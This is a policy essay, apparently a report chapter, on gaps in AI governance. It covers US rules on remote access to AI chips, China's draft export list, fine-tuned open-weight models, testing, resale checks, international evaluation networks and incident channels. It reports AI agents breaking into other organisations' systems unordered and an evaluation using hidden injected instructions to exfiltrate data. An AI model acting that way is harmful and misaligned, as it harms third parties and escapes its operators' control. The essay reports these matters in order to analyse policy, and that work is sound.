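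Since October 2023, American rules have forbidden the unlicensed export of the most advanced AI chips to companies based in China, even through another country. The rules were less clear about whether a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore, and companies built data centres in the region to sell that service. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

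BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on publication, which was scheduled for 19 November. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same date for the rule's issue. An interim final rule applies while the agency is still collecting comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

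Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

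TPP, or total processing performance, measures a chip's speed. If a chip can do *R* trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on numbers that are *b* bits long, then

TPP = 2 × *R* × *b*.

The factor of 2 counts multiplication and addition as separate operations. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculated how many Nvidia chips would exceed the threshold.

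| Chip | TPP each | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

As chips get faster, fewer are needed to reach the threshold, so companies doing ordinary commercial work will reach it more often. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, at less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a company export as a small order without a licence.

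The count includes linked data centres, meaning separate sites that share resources or workloads "as a unified whole", even if the only link is digital. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting 400 H100s at each of two such sites. It could rent 400 from each of two unconnected companies and run separate jobs, but combining the chips for one large training run could make the two sites count as linked.

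The rule also applies when the direct customer isn't Chinese. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a company from a listed country, or supplies models to one. A Singapore firm that rented 2,000 H100s to train a model for a Shanghai company would be covered even if the Shanghai company never accessed the chips. Counting the chips is harder when a firm uses the same ones to serve a model to thousands of clients, a few of them Chinese.

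Chip suppliers have to obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. This goes further than Anthropic's ownership checks on its own customers, because suppliers have to rely on checks made by another business.

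A data centre can also need a licence without buying or moving any chips. If it installed chips for permitted customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence if they want to continue. Counting from 19 November, that period ends on 17 February 2027.

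The US rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those in online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Katten advises companies to confirm the exemption before relying on it, because the rule's introduction suggests that operators of these systems would need a licence after 90 days.

Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS considers these countries likely places for diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month, so an American cloud company can still expand in Malaysia more easily than a local one. The Commerce Department also said it could use import restrictions and additions to the Entity List against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard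 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced licence requirement for model weights (National Law Review, 2026). US export rules so no longer contain a general control on the weights of advanced models, although BIS could still send a developer an individual letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

### What a company can do below the threshold

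The threshold limits how much computing power a company can use at once, without limiting how long it uses it. An H100's TPP of 15,832 corresponds to about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 758 of them achieve 40% of that speed, together they do

758 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second.

Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 16 million of another model's answers took 6 × 10^21 FLOP in the earlier distillation example. These chips would finish it in

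(6 × 10^21) ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 20,000 seconds,

or about five and a half hours. The table applies the same speed to other training runs.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The distillation example | 6 × 10^21 | 5.6 hours |
| A fine-tuning run at the EU's usual minimum for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 4 days |
| Training a model of Kimi K3's size on 400 billion tokens of answers | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10 days |
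| One of the largest Chinese training runs | 2 × 10^25 | 2 years |
| A run at China's proposed compute threshold | 10^26 | Over 10 years |

To finish the 2 × 10^25 run in 90 days, a company would need about 6,400 H100s, more than eight times the threshold. The rule is therefore well suited to catching a large training run on rented chips, but it would rarely catch fine-tuning or distillation. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had a budget of at least $1 million. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $1 million would rent the threshold number of H100s for only about 22 days.

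It would also allow a good deal of ordinary use. At four bits per parameter, the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model take up 1 terabyte, which fits in the memory of two servers with eight 80-gigabyte H100s each. A company could run dozens of copies below the threshold.

A rental below 12 million TPP can still be unlawful, because BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule. BIS now says that an export of chips was already "for" a Chinese company if that company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese company that rents 400 H100s in a centre with 500 would be below the new threshold but would have 80% of the capacity, so the supplier might already have needed a licence under the 2023 rule. Neither control would restrict renting the same 400 chips in a centre with 10,000.

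The new control doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia isn't using exported hardware, and National Law Review notes that the rule's text doesn't cover such rentals. American authorities can investigate a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but the company could still train the same model on the Virginia chips.

### Can BIS regulate a rental?

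A company that rents a chip remotely receives no goods, software or technology. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity, like providing remote access to software, was a service outside its regulations. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 to extend BIS's powers to such services. The bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

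WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for everything in the rule. BIS's support for the bill is evidence against that authority, since an agency has little reason to ask for a power it already has. The government could answer that Congress often clarifies powers that agencies already hold, and that an unpassed bill doesn't change existing law.

Its case is strongest for new shipments. A chip sent to Malaysia is an export, and BIS has long required licences for exports when the seller knows the buyer will put the goods to a forbidden use. The rule adds another forbidden use. The case is weaker when the chips are already in the data centre and only the customers change. BIS then has to call the new rental contract a transfer of the chips, although they stay in the same building with the same owner. WilmerHale also found that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition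 the 90-day licences would lift.

The new reading of the 2023 rule is harder to defend. BIS encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves, but many of them could reasonably have relied on its earlier advice that computing services weren't covered. Companies that believe they followed that advice must now decide whether to report a violation. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing.

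### The argument between Washington and Beijing

BIS says the rule stops companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on chips. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing what he called dangerous loopholes.

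BIS described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. Rush Doshi, who directed China affairs at the National Security Council under President Biden, linked the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang. Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China.

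China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law to business between other countries (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The complaint has some substance, since a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer may now need US permission. But Announcement 48 also gives China a say over technology after a company has moved abroad, as Manus had. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The US rule could become a bargaining item in trade talks, like the suspended Affiliates Rule.

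Investors expected the rule to have an effect. Shares in MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% the next day, while those of Semiconductor Manufacturing International, a Chinese chipmaker, rose by up to 9% on hopes of more demand for Chinese chips. If Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, Washington will lose some of its influence over their training. The switch could take years, and the rule may slow the largest training runs in the meantime.

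### How the two sets of controls fit together

China's draft list would control technology leaving China, while the US rule controls who gets large amounts of computing power from American chips abroad. The table compares their effects on the same activities, assuming China adopts its draft unchanged.

| Activity | China's draft | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company publishes a new 3-trillion-parameter model | Automatic licence may be available | Not covered |
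| A foreign company fine-tunes published Chinese weights for its own customers | Not covered | Normally not covered |
| A foreign company distils a Chinese model through its API | Not covered | Normally not covered |
| A Chinese company trains a leading model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia | Licence if restricted technology leaves China | Licence above 12 million TPP |
| A Chinese company runs a restricted model in its own data centre abroad | Automatic licence may be available | Licence for advanced American chips, normally refused |

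The two governments have opposite aims for Chinese data centres abroad. Beijing would simplify licences for Chinese companies that build and run their own, because it wants them to expand without giving up their technology. Washington already presumes that it will deny direct sales of advanced chips to those companies, wherever they operate, and now limits the computing they can rent instead. A Chinese company could get Beijing's permission to take its model to Singapore but lack the American chips to serve many customers there.

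A Chinese startup that moved its headquarters to Singapore and had no Chinese parent might no longer count as Chinese under the American rule, though BIS says it wants to prevent evasion through restructurings and spin-offs. China's draft could still apply if the startup developed its technology in China and tried to take it abroad or sell it.

A company based in neither country may not need permission from either. Suppose an Indonesian firm downloads Kimi K3, rents 100 H100s from a local data centre, trains the model not to refuse requests and sells access across South-East Asia. Moonshot has already published the weights, so China's draft wouldn't cover the download. The data centre's supplier may need an American licence to ship chips to Indonesia, but the firm doesn't need one to rent them for its own customers. Neither country's controls require anyone to test the altered model before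 the firm sells access to it.

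## What coverage would close the gaps

Suppose a Chinese company trains a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. An Indian firm downloads them and rents 64 H100 chips in a Malaysian data centre. It fine-tunes the model to stop refusing requests and to find software flaws better, then sells access to customers in Kenya. Fine-tuning with 10^22 FLOP would take four and a half days and cost about $17,000, at the chip speed and price in the earlier examples. The example assumes that India, Malaysia and Kenya have no laws of their own requiring tests for dangerous capabilities.

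The EU's AI Act requires a test at the first step if the Chinese company makes the weights available in Europe as part of its business. The model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the company has to evaluate it and reduce its systemic risks. Chinese law requires a security assessment of some services offered to the Chinese public, but the assessment mostly covers their content. China's draft export list would require at most a licence.

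No rule requires a test when the Indian firm alters the model. The firm uses 0.05% of the computing used to train the original model, far below the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers, so it would have no duty to evaluate the altered model even if it sold it in Germany. Renting the chips doesn't trigger a test either. American export rules may have required a licence to ship them to Malaysia, but those rules cover who uses the chips and how many they use, not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

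The sale in Kenya adds no testing duty, so the only compulsory test in the chain is of the original weights, which the Kenyan customers never use. If the customers were in Germany or South Korea, the firm might have to tell them they were dealing with AI.

### Routes and regimes in December 2026

The table shows whether each regime requires that the party using a route test the model, or limits what that party can get. "Partly" means it does so only above a threshold, in some places, or for some parties. The first row covers a developer selling its own model, for comparison.

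| Route | Company promises | EU AI Act | California and New York | South Korea | China's draft export list | US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer sells access to its own model, trained with over 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly | Not | Not |
| Another company hosts published weights unchanged | Not | Not | Not | Partly | Not | Not |
| A firm fine-tunes published weights | Not | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not | Not |
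| A subsidiary or reseller buys hosted access | Partly | Not | Not | Partly | Not | Not |
| A company trains a model on another model's answers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not | Not |
| A company trains a model on chips rented abroad | Not | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

No regime fully covers any of the five routes. Most of the "partly" entries depend on how much computing went into training, and the company promises depend on a customer accepting the terms of service. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Two pending American measures could change the last column, though neither would require anyone to test a model. H.R. 8283 would allow sanctions for distillation, and the suspended Affiliates Rule would extend some export limits to subsidiaries.

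### Measured capability as a trigger

A law could require closer testing of any model that scores above a set level on a dangerous skill, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This would cover fine-tuned and distilled models that stay below the compute thresholds. The European Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, but it needs a reason to look at that model.

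A cheap first test could supply the reason. Ten attempts at a simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460 at the prices UK AISI reported, less than 3% of what the Indian firm spent on fine-tuning. Staff to set up the test and check the results would cost more. The testers would first have to remove the model's refusals, because otherwise a dangerous model could pass by declining to answer.

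Governments have started to build suitable tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. The questions are secret because models learn the answers to widely distributed tests.

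Secrecy would prevent the Indian firm from running the test itself, so it would have to hand its model to a government or an approved tester.

It is also hard to say what score should count as dangerous. A model that answers 67% of chemistry questions may or may not be much help to someone making a nerve agent. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make test results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems became more complex.

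Small companies would also object that they can't predict their score. A score is therefore better for choosing which models to examine more closely than for declaring a model safe or illegal, and compute would still be useful as a second trigger.

### Testing altered versions before publication

The original developer is best placed to find out what fine-tuning could do, because it can still withhold the weights. If the law required the developer to test a deliberately altered version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, Kenyan customers would learn much more about the Indian firm's product than they would from a test of the model as released.

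OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million worth of computing. Testing a model at that budget is expensive for one developer but cheap compared with testing every derivative. Developers have made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. If Alibaba spent $1 million testing each of 20 original models, the cost would be about $200 per derivative.

A university that publishes a small model could not afford this testing, and a rule that required it of every developer would leave open development to large companies. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a way to set priorities suggested by the French institute for AI evaluation. Testers should first establish which decision a test will inform, then start with lightweight tests and go deeper only if they see a warning sign. The university might spend $1,000 on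 fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks and stop there if it still performed poorly on all of them.

The evidence for worst-case testing comes mainly from OpenAI's own account of one release. It shows that a developer can run these tests and use the results, but not that other developers would try as hard to show how dangerous their own models could be. An outside tester would have less reason to limit that effort.

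The EU could introduce this measure without a new law. It already assumes in its guidelines that the original developer can foresee the effects of modifications below the one-third threshold. The European Commission could state that evaluating a model's systemic risk includes fine-tuning it to remove refusals and add dangerous skills. This would apply to the Chinese company in the example, though the Commission would have trouble enforcing it against a developer with no staff or assets in Europe.

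### Contracts with hosts

A test before publication can't cover everything a later user will do. The companies that host altered models could fill some of this gap by agreeing to retest a model after significant changes. The Malaysian data centre, for instance, could refuse to serve the Indian firm's model to customers until the model had a test result. A contract can impose this duty in countries that have no AI law.

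The contract would have to define what counts as a significant change. Removing refusals, training on hacking or weapons data, and connecting the model to new tools would all qualify, but teaching it a shop's returns policy would not. Because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, the host might run a quick refusal test after every change and run capability tests only after the riskier ones.

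A model that only describes a software flaw could become much more dangerous once it can use a terminal, so new tools require a different kind of test. Singapore's institute recommends testing the whole system that people use, in a realistic environment, and judging the steps it takes as well as the outcome.

Data centres would probably object to requiring tests. A company that rents out bare chips often doesn't know what its customers run on them, and many customers want it that way. A customer could protect its data by commissioning the test itself and giving the data centre only the result. But a data centre that insisted on testing could still lose business to one that didn't.

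Governments could reduce that problem by making the clause a condition of chip export licences. Under the US rule of November 2026, chip suppliers already have to obtain records of a data centre's customer checks, so they could ask for proof of testing at the same time. There is little evidence yet on whether hosts would enforce such a clause. The 2023 fine-tuning experiments showed only that a host can make harmful fine-tuning less effective.

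### Ownership checks along the resale chain

Hosted models need a different measure, because the main problem is that the developer doesn't know who the customer is. The Atlantic Council's proposal would require resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners. To cover a whole chain of resellers, it would have to require each seller to check the next buyer and share the record with the developer or a regulator on request.

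One way to limit the burden would be to check only heavy users, but Anthropic's own figures show the weakness of this. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to about 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba. That comes to

28,800,000 ÷ (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day,

which a programmer could easily reach in ordinary work. A volume limit on single accounts would have missed most of this campaign, if the traffic was spread fairly evenly.

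Providers would have to connect the accounts through payment details, network data or similar requests, and share the patterns with each other. Ownership checks make more sense for resellers and large companies, where there are fewer owners to check than there are among 25,000 false names. Honest firms would still have to spend time on the checks and provide documents, and OpenAI objects to deciding access by nationality alone. The spyware trade also suggests that some sellers would register new companies to avoid them.

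These checks would do nothing about the Indian firm, which downloaded its model and never needed an account with the developer.

### The network of AI institutes

If Kenya wanted to know whether the original Chinese model was dangerous, it could save effort by accepting a British test. Kenya and Britain both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as do Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India are not members. Governments set up the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

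The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has carried out three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in November 2024, and the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls it a proof of concept. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

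The third exercise, published in July 2025, was about AI agents. Britain led the cybersecurity part, and the European Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

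The Singapore-led team assembled 158 tasks, half on each subject, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Two models worked as agents, using simulated tools so they couldn't harm anyone. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data to an outsider. The agent then had to ignore the instruction without refusing the user's request.

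Two other models graded the agents, and human reviewers graded them too. The team calculated

discrepancy rate = tasks on which human and model grades differ ÷ tasks the human could grade.

This rate matters if one country relies on another's results. Two institutes may test the same model and reach different conclusions because their graders disagree about what counts as a failure. Seah and colleagues wrote that the exercise was mainly about such problems of method, not the models' results. They didn't list the United States as a participant.

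### Accepting another country's results

By July 2026, the network had completed its first guidance on good testing practice, which includes the settings testers use, how they score answers and how hard they try to bring out a model's abilities. AISI gives comparability as one aim, but mentions no agreement among members to accept each other's results.

An agreement to share assessment results could save a lot of work. If ten members each wanted to assess the same 20 models a year, they would run 200 assessments working separately, or 20 if they divided the models up. Smaller countries would gain most, because they could use results they couldn't afford to produce.

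The certificate would have to identify exactly which weights the institute tested. A digital fingerprint of the file could do this, because it changes whenever anyone alters the weights. Kenya would then know that the British result didn't apply to the Indian firm's version. But the fingerprint would also change if someone compressed the model to save memory, so members would have to agree on which changes require a new test.

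Members also have to trust tests they can't see. Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish their purpose and methods but withhold hazardous questions on weapons and hacking, so Kenya might receive a score without the questions behind it. If private companies did some of the testing, their independence would matter as well. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to control what they publish and refuse any payment that depends on the findings. A government should require at least this much of a private tester before accepting its certificate from abroad.

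National interest is the larger obstacle. NIST said in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and no government will readily let a foreign institute decide whether its own companies' models are dangerous. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests more modest work, such as agreeing on what a company's safety framework should contain and what information members should share. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two willing institutes can do more.

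Members could begin by accepting each other's warnings but not each other's clearances. If one institute found a dangerous skill, the others would treat the model as risky until they had tested it. A mistake would then usually lead only to an unnecessary test. A government could still misuse the system by issuing warnings about a rival's products, so each warning would need enough detail for another institute to check it.

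### Incident reports and the US–China channel

Some dangerous models will get past every test, and governments will need to learn quickly of any harm they cause. After a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries also agreed to a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet by November.

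The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 without anyone ordering them to. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain that no one had ordered it.

How well this works depends on details the governments still had to settle after the summit. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defined an incident and who would answer at each end. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government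 tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

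The channel connects only two governments. If someone in Kenya used the Indian firm's model to attack a hospital, the hospital would know about the attack, the firm might know who had used the model, and the Chinese developer might know nothing. Washington and Beijing would have no obvious reason to use the channel. A wider system would need a common report that lists the model, any known alterations, the company hosting it and the damage.

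Writing such a report takes few resources compared with testing a model, but companies fear lawsuits and governments don't want to reveal weaknesses in their networks. Triolo thought the US–China channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information. Domestic reporting has problems too. The European Commission learned of some OpenAI and Anthropic incidents from the press. An international system would receive even less if companies don't report fully at home.

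### Certifying countries

Any country could ignore the measures described so far. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving countries a commercial reason to take part. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. Each country would supervise its own companies.

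Certified countries would refuse to import products that uncertified countries made with AI, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips and models. A stronger version would make these trade limits a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one would then risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would not depend on governments deciding each time whether to punish a country.

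The scheme draws on international bodies for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. Trager and colleagues describe one possible standard, under which countries would license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to refuse to serve unlicensed AI companies and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. A country without expert inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

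In the four-country example, suppose India, Malaysia and Kenya had certificates but China didn't. Kenya would have to refuse the Indian firm's service because it contains an uncertified Chinese model. India would have to police the firm, and Malaysia would license the data centre. This would stop a firm that obeys the law. It would also cut Kenya off from cheap Chinese models that most people use harmlessly.

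A dishonest firm could rename the model and hide where it came from. Customs officers can inspect an imported aircraft part but not a downloaded model. American companies already use Chinese models without their customers' knowledge. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. Chips are easier to control because few companies make the best ones, but a firm that needs only 64 can find them in many places.

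The standards they sketch would also need to change to cover this firm, whose fine-tuning used 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of their suggested threshold. They want regulators to require security measures against forbidden fine-tuning, but no developer can guarantee that such measures will work once it has published the weights. Taken literally, this requirement would prohibit open release of the models it covers, which open-weight developers would strongly oppose.

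A country's incentive to join the scheme depends on who else joins. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from AI exports, and complying would cost it $1 billion. If certified countries buy half of those exports, staying outside would cost $5 billion, so joining makes sense. If the largest markets leave and the remaining members buy only 5%, staying outside would cost $500 million, so the country would gain by leaving too. Trager and colleagues warn that, in the stronger version of the scheme, the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade of others.

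A worldwide scheme is unlikely at present. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If neither the United States nor China joined, the members would have to give up most of the best models and the chips to run them, or make exceptions so large that the certificate would mean little.

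The proposal covers only civilian uses, so military AI would be excluded even if everyone joined. National laws often exclude it too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found repeated exemptions for defence or national security in its sample, and many of the rules that apply instead are unpublished. A military tool like ChatBIT would therefore fall outside both the proposal and national laws with these exemptions.

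A smaller club of countries is more realistic. Trager and colleagues think it could start sooner because fewer governments would have to agree. Aligned governments would also share sensitive information more willingly, but outsiders would be less likely to accept the club's standards. The EU already does something similar on its own by making access to its market depend on compliance with the AI Act. Some members of the institutes' network could agree to buy altered models for government use only from firms that had tested them. The Indian firm would then have a reason to test its model if it wanted to sell to Kenyan hospitals, and Kenya would not have to ban anything.

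### The case for spending on defences instead

All these measures try to influence who gets a dangerous model or what they can do with it. Reed Albergotti argued in Semafor in July 2026 that this approach won't work for open models. He thought Kimi K3 was less impressive in use than in benchmarks and that Chinese open models couldn't yet do much damage, though later ones might. Users can remove open models' safeguards, and he called enforcing a ban "futile". He wanted people to start preparing for a world in which anyone can download a powerful model and use it without restrictions.

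Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set out the theory behind this position in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps, while adaptation means acting on the last three once the capability has spread.

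For an attack on a hospital, avoidance means making the attempt harder or less attractive, for example through a credible threat of prosecution. Defence means making the attempt fail, by fixing software flaws or training staff to recognise fraudulent emails. Remedy means limiting the damage afterwards, with backup power, spare systems and practised plans for restoring service.

One argument for shifting effort to these steps is that training a model to a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 by 2024. As costs fall, a rule based on a fixed level of capability has to cover ever smaller developers, eventually perhaps individuals. Bernardi and colleagues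 think that would be impractical and undesirable.

Safeguards can fail even where laws require them. Weights leak, fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply, and some countries will probably keep permissive laws. Restrictions also block good uses. A model that can't answer questions about viruses is less useful to both terrorists and medical students.

In the four-country example, a Kenyan hospital that has repaired its software is safer from the Indian firm's model, every other model and human hackers. It needs no cooperation from China, India or Malaysia, and it doesn't have to know who made the model. Such defences protect better than any of the coverage measures against someone who breaks the rules.

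Defences are weaker against some dangers. Old hospital equipment takes longer to replace than software, and a poor country may not be able to afford new equipment. Defending a population against a new disease is harder still. Bernardi and colleagues accept that technology may move faster than institutions can adapt and that some damage may be permanent. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, not a replacement.

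A simple model shows why the two approaches can work together. If attackers make *N* attempts, a share *p* succeeds and each success causes damage *d*, the expected harm is

*H* = *N* × *p* × *d*.

Testing and access limits mainly reduce *N*, while defences reduce *p* and *d*. With 1,000 attempts and a 10% success rate, 100 attacks succeed. Halving either the attempts or the success rate leaves 50, and halving both leaves 25. But if open weights mean controls stop only 5% of attempts, a government with a limited budget would do much better to spend it on halving the success rate. Albergotti's case is strongest for hacking with open models, where controls are easy to escape and many defences work quickly.

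Even then, defenders have to know what to prepare for. Bernardi and colleagues' plan for adaptation starts with identifying and assessing risks. They recommend tests before release, outside scrutiny, incident reports and cooperation between the institutes. These recommendations largely overlap with the measures for better coverage. Testing a deliberately altered model would show hospitals which flaws to repair first, even if no government could stop the model's release.

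The two sides still disagree about money and restrictions. Someone who accepts Albergotti's argument could support capability tests and incident reports but would see little point in banning imports of Chinese models. His argument doesn't apply to ownership checks, because those cover hosted models, whose providers can still refuse a customer.

Release dates are harder to settle. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer releases a model gradually so that others have time to adapt. A company that hosts its model can start with selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. An open-weight developer can give defenders the same head start only by delaying publication, and in the example the Chinese company would make that decision.
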